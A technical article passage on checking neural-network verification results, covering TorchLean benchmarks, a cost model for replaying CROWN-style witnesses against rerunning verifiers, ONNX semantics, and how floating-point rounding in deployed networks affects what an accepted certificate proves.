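### The MNIST and digit results

George and colleagues ran TorchLean on 30 instances from MNIST-FC, a competition benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers.

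| Program | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN, backward from the margin | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with imported α slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside producer, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside producer, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

The Lean rows measure TorchLean's own bound calculations, although the last row uses slopes supplied from outside. The 13 results are the producer's claims, and George and colleagues note that these can be trusted only after Lean replays the exported witnesses. They report no such replay, so at least seven of the 13 have no matching result from Lean. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Lean would accept a strong producer's witness or how long the check would take.

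Importing the slopes saved time but proved no additional properties. George and colleagues suggest that better results would need tighter intermediate bounds, splitting or both. This fits the earlier finding that much of α-CROWN's strength comes from optimising the slopes used to compute l and u. Slopes chosen for the producer's tight bounds may help little when the checker uses loose interval boxes.

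The other measurement used a linear classifier with 64 inputs and 10 outputs, and let each input vary by 0.02. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the Lean checker certified 318 as robust. Each check read a small witness and tested the margin, which took 0.032 milliseconds on average and 0.057 at most. However, the test involved no relaxation, slopes or intermediate bounds, because a linear classifier has no hidden neurons.

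### Changes since the paper

According to the project's current overview, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean now takes its configurable arithmetic from FloatLib. FloatLib now has a proof tool that reads an operation's Lean code and proves a bound on its rounding error in any IEEE format. TorchLean's developers have connected this tool to their tensor operations and used it to bound the error of the softmax in FlashAttention, a fast attention algorithm. Such bounds could help close the gap between the CROWN theorem and the running checker, but the overview lists no theorem that does so.

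The overview is also more careful than the paper, which calls its Lean rows "Lean-verified". According to the overview, an accepted witness shows only that the program accepted the file. A guarantee also needs the soundness theorem with all its assumptions, and a Lean proof needs kernel-checked evidence of acceptance. A run in Float can't supply that evidence, but a checker that used dyadic numbers could, at least for small networks, because the kernel can compute with integers.

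The paper's planned work includes support for cutting planes and dual-feasibility checks, which would test a solver's multipliers directly. Neither appears in the current overview. Another verifier, NY, already exports witnesses containing multipliers from its CROWN analysis. Each witness lists exact rational Farkas multipliers and the linear constraints to combine, with no floating-point numbers. A separate checker, Clean, replays the witnesses.

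## The cost of checking compared with running the verifier again

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) sets two conditions for proof checking to be worthwhile: the checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and it must give strong guarantees. Neither condition concerns the checker's running time, which depends on how much of the verifier's work was search that the checker can skip.

### A cost model

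One backward pass from the margin to the inputs is a convenient unit of work. For a CROWN-style verifier with branch and bound, the cost depends on:

- R, the work of one full round of bounds, from the first hidden layer to the margin
- T₀, the number of optimisation steps before the first split
- N, the number of cases the verifier bounds after that
- T, the number of optimisation steps in each case
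- S, the work of choosing one split

Each split creates two cases, so there are N/2 splits and N/2 + 1 leaves. If every case inherits the intermediate bounds from the root, the totals are roughly:

- producer: (T₀ + 1)R + NT + (N/2)S
- checker: R + N/2 + 1

The checker does one round with the final slopes and one pass per leaf. It skips the cases that the verifier split further, and it doesn't have to choose any splits.

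The formula omits some of the producer's work. Each optimisation step also computes a gradient, which roughly doubles the computation. By default, α,β-CROWN also searches for a counterexample before attempting a proof. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents MATLAB's interface to the verifier, lists 64 restarts of 100 steps each for this search, or 6,400 gradient steps.

### Iteration counts and an example

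In 2021, *Beta-CROWN* used 20 optimisation steps. MathWorks lists defaults of at most 100 steps before branching and 50 per case, and the optimiser stops early after 10 steps without improvement. For a power-grid benchmark, Hugging Face's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml* sets 200 steps before branching and 50 per case. For ACAS Xu, a MathWorks example reproduces the α,β-CROWN developers' settings, which select plain CROWN, a method with no slopes to optimise.

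Tree sizes vary even more. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), the BICCOS paper, reports that without cuts, the verifier visited an average of about 907 cases per problem on Tiny ImageNet and 63,810 on a small convolutional network for CIFAR images. These averages cover only verified problems that needed splitting.

The experiments on the CIFAR network used 20 steps per bound. If all 20 run in each of the 63,810 cases, the producer does about 1.28 million passes. The checker does one pass for each of the tree's roughly 31,900 leaves, a fortieth as many. With 50 steps per case, the producer would do 100 times as many passes as the checker.

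Choosing the splits adds to the producer's work. α,β-CROWN's default heuristic tries three candidate neurons and bounds both cases of each, which takes six quick passes per choice, or about 190,000 over the whole tree. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses more computation for each choice. Its version of Marabou simulates two levels of splits for ten candidates, which takes 60 rounds of bound propagation per decision. The paper reports up to 57% more solved instances across the two verifiers tested.

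The witness can omit this simulation unless the verifier keeps a result from it. For instance, Davis and colleagues let Marabou treat a neuron as active from then on if it is active in both simulated cases. The witness then needs a proof for each case, and the checker has to check both.

A better search usually reduces the checker's work too. With its automatic settings, BICCOS lowered the average number of cases on the CIFAR network to 9,903, so the checker would have about 5,000 leaves to check instead of 31,900. But the search also used 507 cuts on average, and each cut in the witness would need its own proof.

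### Where the saving disappears

The ratio of 40 leaves out the first term, R, which can dominate when there are few cases. In the network with seven layers of 250 neurons, proving the intermediate bounds takes about 1,800 times as much work as the final pass. If the producer repeats the full round in each of 100 steps, as LeCates and Wu describe for Luna, the checker still does about 100 times less work than the producer. If the producer instead computes the intermediate bounds once and optimises only the final slopes, it does the work of about 1,900 final passes and the checker does about 1,800, so checking saves only 5%. If plain CROWN proves the property at once, checking saves nothing.

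Luna reduces R by running a backward pass only for neurons that interval bounds leave unstable, and a checker can do the same.

Hardware differences can also cancel out the time saved by checking. Li and colleagues report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of cases at once. Suppose the producer's GPU does 20 times as many operations per second in single precision as the checker's CPU does in double, and sound arithmetic triples the number of operations. Each of the checker's passes would then take 60 times as long as one of the producer's. In the CIFAR example, checking would take one and a half times as long as the producer's passes.

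The gap is much smaller for small networks. LeCates and Wu ran Luna on 40 CPU cores and on an Nvidia A100 GPU. On the safeNLP text classifiers, Luna averaged 0.47 seconds per instance on the CPU and 2.27 seconds on the GPU. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, which have millions of parameters, the CPU version finished 170 of 200 instances within five minutes, while the GPU version finished all of them.

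Verifiers that split the input box can produce very large trees of cases that each take little compute. On LSNC, a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, one method that Zhou and colleagues tested went through 92 million cases in 99 seconds to prove 40 properties. About half of the cases would be leaves, so a checker would have to process a leaf every two microseconds to match the verifier's speed. If the verifier used plain CROWN, the checker would still do about half the verifier's work, because it could skip only the cases that are not leaves.

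Storing anything the checker could compute also takes a lot of space when the tree is large. Without Zhou and colleagues' improvements, α,β-CROWN needed 142 million cases on LSNC. Storing a six-input box in double precision for each leaf would take 6.8 gigabytes. If every split halves one side of a box, the witness only needs to record which side, which takes one byte per split, or 71 megabytes in total. The checker can then derive the boxes with a few additions. TorchLean's format also wastes space by storing linear bounds that the checker could compute.

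The estimate of checking time doesn't apply to formats that leave out the multipliers. APTPchecker, for example, has to search again inside each leaf. This search can take longer than the original verifier's, which may have used a cut or learned clause that the file doesn't record.

### Four separate costs

A claim that checking is "cheap" can refer to the producer's overhead, the witness's size, the checking time or the peak memory, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

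A checker can verify a large witness with little memory. In the CIFAR example, suppose each leaf has 2,000 unstable neurons and the witness stores one byte per slope. The slopes for the final passes then take up about 64 megabytes in the file, but a checker that reads one leaf at a time holds only 2 kilobytes of them in memory, besides the network and the shared bounds. The producer may need far more memory than the checker because it must keep the data for unfinished parts of the proof. Marabou's original proof production, for example, added little running time but often ran out of memory.

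The table collects measurements from the earlier sections. The ratio is checking time divided by verification or solving time, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| System and task | Verify or solve | Check | Ratio | Checker's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with proof minimisation, CORA | about 1,580 s | 266 s | 0.17 | floating point |
| Picid, ACAS Xu, one core | 256 s | 173 s | 0.68 | arbitrary precision |
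| Imandra checker, robot navigation | 5.62 s | 26.72 s | 4.8 | exact |
| APTPchecker, 54 of Marabou's proofs | – | 9 s | – | floating point (Gurobi) |
| Exact integer solver with VIPR, 53 easy problems | 32.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.03 | exact |
| TorchLean, linear digit classifier | – | 0.00003 s | – | floating point |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks range from a classifier with no hidden layers to a network with 1,750 hidden neurons, and one row has no neural networks. A slower producer also improves the ratio, even if the checker is no faster. If α,β-CROWN proved the CORA properties in 10 seconds, the ratio for a 266-second check would be much worse. The averages cover only problems that the programs finished, and the VIPR row uses a shifted geometric mean.

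*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that new data structures, tested separately from the minimisation, made both verification and checking slightly faster on most benchmarks.

No row gives a measurement for the case the cost model describes, which is a sound replay of optimised CROWN bounds on a network with hidden layers. The predicted factor of 40 is therefore still an estimate of the number of passes, and nobody appears to have published a running time to compare it with.

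### Running the same verifier again

A second run of the same program on the same input repeats its bugs and takes as much computation as the first. It can still expose a hardware fault or a result that depends on the order of parallel operations. A rerun with different settings is more useful. α,β-CROWN can compute in single or double precision, so a property that it proves only in single precision is suspect. It also has two methods for bounding convolutions, "patches" and "matrix", so a rerun with one could catch a bug in the other. These reruns require no new software, but they would not catch bugs in the code they share.

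### Luna and other second verifiers

An independent verifier can catch errors in the original verifier's code without changing it. Luna is a good candidate because it reimplements α-CROWN in about 20,000 lines of C++, while α,β-CROWN relies on the Python library auto_LiRPA. On a GPU, Luna and auto_LiRPA both finished all 2,005 test instances, and Luna was faster on average on every benchmark. On CIFAR-100, Luna averaged 13.3 seconds, compared with 25.4 for auto_LiRPA. Luna also starts in about half a second instead of nearly five, which matters when a user wants to recheck many easy properties.

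Agreement between the two is evidence against a bug in how either program handles a layer, but they share some weaknesses. Both use the Torch library, and LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees hold only "modulo floating-point rounding". Luna has no branch and bound, so on its own it can confirm only properties that need no splits. Its developers are connecting it to Marabou and plan to add proof production.

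Different verifiers may also share more code than users expect. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both rely on auto_LiRPA, so a bug there could make both accept the same false property.

Two programs can compute different bounds that are both true, such as lower bounds of 0.1 and −0.2 on the same output. LeCates and Wu attribute some differences on ACAS Xu to the optimisers stopping at different local optima. Only an actual output outside a claimed interval, or two claimed intervals that don't overlap, proves that at least one program is wrong.

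The main limitation of using a second verifier is that it has to find its own proof. This is feasible on ACAS Xu, where the comparison by Zhou and colleagues lists 138 verified properties for α,β-CROWN and 137 for PyRAT, although PyRAT took about five times as long in total. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks from computer systems, α,β-CROWN verified 194 properties and PyRAT 53, so PyRAT could confirm at most about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's results. A witness is most valuable for the results that the second verifier can't confirm, because a checker doesn't need a search method as strong as the producer's.

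### SoundnessBench and consistency tests

Tests can find a bug before anyone relies on a wrong verdict, and fixing that bug improves every later run. However, it is hard to know the correct verdict for each test. SoundnessBench avoids this problem by using networks trained to contain known counterexamples, which exposed errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT at VNN-COMP 2026.

Consistency tests need no prepared counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values lie within the computed bounds. In the example network, suppose a verifier computes an upper bound of 1 for z1, whose true maximum is 2. A quarter of the input box violates this bound, so ten random inputs would have a 94% chance of exposing the error. If the computed bound were 1.9, only 0.25% of the box would violate it, and ten inputs would have about a 2.5% chance. In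 a network with hundreds of inputs, the violating region can be far smaller.

Luna's test suite checks that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds. This test can catch bounds that are too loose, but it would miss a false bound that is too tight.

Passing any number of tests proves nothing about the next property, and ACT itself received penalties at VNN-COMP 2026.

### Proving the propagation rules once

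Many soundness errors are mistakes in the mathematics, such as using a neuron's lower bounding line where the sign of the coefficient requires the upper one. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* shows how to rule these out before a verifier runs. A developer writes the bounding rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and a program called ProveSound tries to prove that each rule always gives true bounds. ProveSound represents the surrounding network by symbols instead of particular weights, so it can express the soundness of a rule as a formula that a general-purpose solver can test.

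At best, this approach requires the least work, because one proof covers every network that uses the rule and later verification runs take no extra time. It is especially useful for a new activation function, where the developer would otherwise have to write and check a proof by hand.

The proof is about the rule in real arithmetic, so a programmer can still make an indexing error in the GPU version, and rounding can still make a bound false. The solver that proves the rule also becomes part of the trusted computing base. A witness check covers the implementation and the rounding for one result, however the producer computed it, but it adds computation for every result.

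The approaches work well together. A proved rule can serve as the specification for a checker. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest implementing the same checking algorithm in several languages to trade precision against speed. A user could run a fast version on every result and a slower, formally verified one on the results that matter most. SoundnessBench can test the checkers. Whenever a verifier wrongly answers "unsat" on a SoundnessBench instance, its witness must contain an error, so a checker that accepts that witness has a bug.

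## What an accepted witness proves about the network

When a correct checker accepts a witness, it proves that the network, computed in exact arithmetic with its stored weights, has a positive margin for every real input in the stated box. Most checkers also produce a lower bound on the margin, which is a stronger result. For the example network, the witness with slope and intercept 0.6667 proves that f is at least 0.1665 whenever x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1.

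The theorem covers only the box, and somebody still has to decide whether the box describes the right situations. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a system encodes a yes/no input as 1 or 0. A box from 0 to 1 also contains meaningless values such as 0.97, so the proof covers more than it needs to. If the system resizes or normalises an image before the network receives it, a box around the processed image may instead leave out changes to the original that the user cares about.

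A rejection is no evidence for or against the property, and only a counterexample shows that a property is false. The checker rejected the upper lines with slope and intercept 0.6666 even though the property is true, and it would also reject any witness for the false property with the constant 2.9.

### What must still be trusted

The theorem is about the network and the property as the checker read them. Earlier sections covered the user's reliance on the checking code, its compiler, its arithmetic and the hardware. The user also relies on the export step that created the model file, the code that reads the model and property files, and the checker's definition of each operation. These three are harder to prove correct because the file formats don't fully define what the files mean.

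Most verifiers read networks in ONNX, an exchange format that describes a network as a graph of operations. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators in ONNX, of which the platform supports only some. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation of the convolution operator explained it in a single sentence, with no mathematical definition. Other entries refer readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), a working group called SONNX has started on a profile for safety-related systems that will define the operators more precisely. The group had announced no release date when *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) described the new version of the property language.

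Roy and colleagues work around the missing definitions by defining VNN-LIB 2.0 relative to a "network theory", a list of everything the model format must supply, including the number types and the function that each model computes. They formalised the language in the proof assistant Agda, so a developer can prove that a checker interprets a property correctly. But the proof requires a concrete network theory for ONNX, which somebody has to write and trust.

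The number types also affect what a property means. A VNN-LIB 2.0 file declares a type such as float32 for each input and output, and Roy and colleagues expect a network theory to interpret float32 as the set of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Under this interpretation, the property is about the floating-point network. Roy and colleagues also show how to derive a version of the language in which the same file describes a property over the real numbers, and an accepted witness proves this real-number property.

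A property file doesn't identify its model. The user pairs the two when starting the verifier, and the version of the ONNX operators comes from the model file. A witness should therefore include a cryptographic hash of both files, so nobody can mistake a proof about one network for a proof about another. A checker should also reject any operator it does not know. For a plain ReLU network, the checker needs to define only a few operations, and a reader can compare those with the export code by hand.

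### Why the deployed network is a different function

The deployed network rounds after most operations, so it computes a different function from the one in the theorem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* illustrates this with the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. A correct proof that SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic therefore does not hold for the program.

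The stored weights don't determine the deployed function either. Cordeiro and colleagues list several causes:

- ONNX does not specify the order of additions.
- Parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next.
- Libraries choose between different convolution algorithms, such as direct loops and Fourier transforms, depending on which is faster.
- Runtime software may merge two layers into one, which changes the weights.
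- Standard mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential differently.

Two verdicts can therefore contradict each other without either program having a bug. If the true minimum of a margin is 10⁻⁹, a witness can prove the property while the floating-point reference run that Ladner and colleagues use at VNN-COMP produces an output just below zero. The competition would then count the "unsat" verdict as incorrect. Conversely, when competition networks were translated into C for the software-level benchmark, the counterexamples for two of 208 false properties no longer worked.

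### The argument of Szász and colleagues

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. They argue that users need practical soundness, but verifiers are designed for theoretical soundness. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it only makes the result more reliable for the exact function. The same objection applies to a witness checked with fractions.

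*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* had already shown that verification becomes unsound if it ignores floating-point error in the verifier or in the deployed network. Szász and colleagues add that careful rounding in the verifier is not enough. Interval arithmetic is guaranteed to contain the deployed network's result if it uses the same number format and order of operations as that network, but not if the deployment may use any order.

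Bounds that are correct for exact arithmetic can exclude the output a processor computes. In double precision, adding 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right involves no rounding, so outward-rounded interval arithmetic returns exactly 2. In the order 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³, rounding removes each 1, and the processor returns 0. The interval contains the exact sum but not this output.

A verifier could try to find the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the terms from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always find it. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

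The researchers also tested verifiers on digit classifiers altered to behave differently depending on the numerical precision or the order of additions. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. All ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, failed the precision test and the hardest test of operation order. The order test is weaker evidence of a practical danger, since its network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a sound verifier should still account for operation order, because users can rarely list every order their software might use.

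These networks were built to mislead verifiers. Murray also looked at ordinary networks, using a certifier that computes in exact fractions and that its developers proved correct with the program verifier Dafny (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025). On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for tiny input changes, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual distances.

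The result was different for the digit classifier whose rounding errors Murray had amplified. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. It refuted 204 and 370 certificates on two other altered networks. The certifier's calculations were correct each time, but they applied to the exact function. The gap therefore seems small for networks from a trusted source, but users can't ignore it when they accept weights from a stranger.

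### Adding the execution error to the required margin

A witness can cover the deployed network if it proves a large enough margin. Suppose the witness proves that the exact margin is at least m on the whole box, and a separate proof shows that the deployed margin never differs from the exact one by more than E. Then the deployed margin is at least m − E, so the checker only has to require m > E instead of m > 0.

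The intermediate bounds that the checker has already proved can supply E. Suppose the exact output hⱼ of each neuron in a layer has size at most Hⱼ, and the deployed value differs from it by at most eⱼ. For a neuron in the next layer with n weights wⱼ and constant b, the error before the activation is at most

Σ|wⱼ|eⱼ + γ(|b| + Σ|wⱼ|(Hⱼ + eⱼ)), where γ = (1 + ε)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

Here ε is the unit roundoff of the deployed format. The first sum carries earlier errors forward, and the second part bounds the new rounding errors. A ReLU never increases an error. The input error is zero because the deployed network can only receive inputs its format can represent. The checker must also rule out overflow and add a tiny term for products close to zero.

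In the example, the error in z1 and z2 is at most about 6ε. They contribute 12ε to the margin, and the output layer adds about 22.5ε, so E is less than 35ε for the formats in this table. Each format represents all the example's weights exactly.

| Deployed format | ε | Error bound E | Margin left from 0.1665 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 2⁻⁵³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.166 |
| Single precision | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.000002 | 0.166 |
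| Half precision | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.017 | 0.149 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 0.137 | 0.029 |

The witness proves the property for all four. With an 8-bit format that keeps four significant bits, ε is 1/16 and the formula gives an error above 2, so this witness would not be enough to prove the property.

The formula holds for every order of additions, which answers much of the objection by Szász and colleagues. For the sum of 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, the same kind of bound allows an error of about 6, so the guaranteed range includes both 2 and 0. Finding the exact worst order may be NP-hard, but computing a looser bound takes about as much computation as running the network. A bound for single precision also covers the same weights in double precision. It doesn't cover a deployment that first rounds the weights to a shorter format, because rounding the weights also changes the exact function.

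A CROWN-style witness would still need E even if it followed the deployed order of operations. In the example, the backward pass relies on x2 cancelling exactly in z1 + z2, but the deployed network rounds z1 and z2 separately, so the cancellation is only approximate.

A similar problem affects classifiers. The verifier computes the margin by subtracting one class's weights from another's before multiplying, while the deployed network computes two scores and compares them. If both scores contain the same large term, it cancels in the exact margin, but the rounding errors it causes may not. The checker must therefore bound the error of each score separately and add the two bounds.

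### Certification under floating-point execution

Murray's certifier, from March 2026, applies this idea to complete networks. It tests whether the margin at one input is large enough to survive any allowed change. To cover the deployed network, it also subtracts two bounds on execution error, one at the central input and one that holds for every input within the allowed distance. It needs the first because it starts from a margin that the deployed network computed. A witness starts from a bound on the exact function, so it needs only the second.

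The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified on six networks in single precision. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Execution error included | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
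| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss is small on most networks but large on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the changes being certified, so the rounding allowance is large compared with the effect of those changes. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network and loses about one percentage point.

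The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision. The difference between the two runs, plus a proved error bound for the double-precision run, gives a tighter limit on the single-precision error at that input. The measured neuron values also tighten the error bound for nearby inputs.

Standard certification took 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of 5.5 to 192 seconds per network. Including the execution error lost no certificates in double precision, but in half precision the certifier approved nothing. It also rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted.

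Where a method accounts for rounding makes a large difference. GPUPoly's losses in Murray's tests came from adding an allowance to each product in its analysis, because these allowances grow through the layers. On CIFAR-10, the share of images it both verified and classified correctly fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even with the reduced allowance. Murray's method adds one term to the final margin, and its share fell from 35.95% to 27.52% with the extra measurements. This supports keeping the execution error out of a witness's linear bounds and subtracting it at the end. The simple formula above may still be too loose for deep networks, because it adds up the absolute values of the weights at every layer. Murray mostly avoids the resulting growth with spectral norms.

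The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory excludes activations that round, such as the sigmoid. Murray leaves fused operators, special hardware kernels and reduced-precision accelerators to future work. The tests ran the networks with a simple single-threaded program instead of TensorFlow, which replaces some tiny results with zero.

A user therefore needs evidence that the deployed system follows the assumed error model. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for checking the results of individual runs when machines round differently. It combines standard error bounds for each operator with thresholds measured on real hardware, and traces a disputed result to a single operator. The protocol could expose a deployment with larger errors than the proof allows, but the measured thresholds are not worst-case limits, and each check covers only one run.

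### Verifying the floating-point program itself

Another approach is to verify the code that will run. A C program specifies the number types and the order of operations, and general software verifiers can reason about both. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, from October 2025, tests eight software verifiers on 912 C programs written for the study. The properties are known to be true for 450 programs and false for the other 462. Each verifier had up to 900 seconds of processor time per program.

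On average, the tools gave a correct answer on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. The rest were timeouts, memory failures, errors or "unknown". The results depended strongly on the kind of program:

| Programs | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 16% | 14% |
| Small synthetic networks, four groups | 5.9% to 9.8% | 0% to 4.4% |
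| Reinforcement learning networks | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density networks | 0% | 0% |

In 215 of the 225 incorrect answers, the tool reported a violation where none existed. The other ten all came from the tool PeSCo, which declared false properties true. ESBMC gave the most correct answers among the tools that made no errors, but it proved only 76 of the 450 true properties. On the same benchmark, ESBMC's 2025 version later solved 231 programs with ten errors, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

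The largest network in the benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, less than a third as many weights as the network with seven layers of 250 neurons used for the size estimates. Even for networks this small, a proof about the C code applies to the deployed program only if the compiler preserves the order of operations and the mathematical library matches the verifier's model of it. For now, software verifiers are more useful for checking single layers or activation functions than whole networks. For example, they could help confirm an error bound for one activation function, and a checker could then include that bound in E.

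A system's designer can also choose a network that is easier to verify. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in quantised networks, which compute with integers, the order of additions does not affect the result, provided no sum overflows. The rounding steps between layers are then part of the network's definition. A witness could treat each rounding step as a small relaxation, since rounding to the nearest integer changes a value by at most 1/2. Every other operation would be exact, so the checker and the deployed network could compute the same function.
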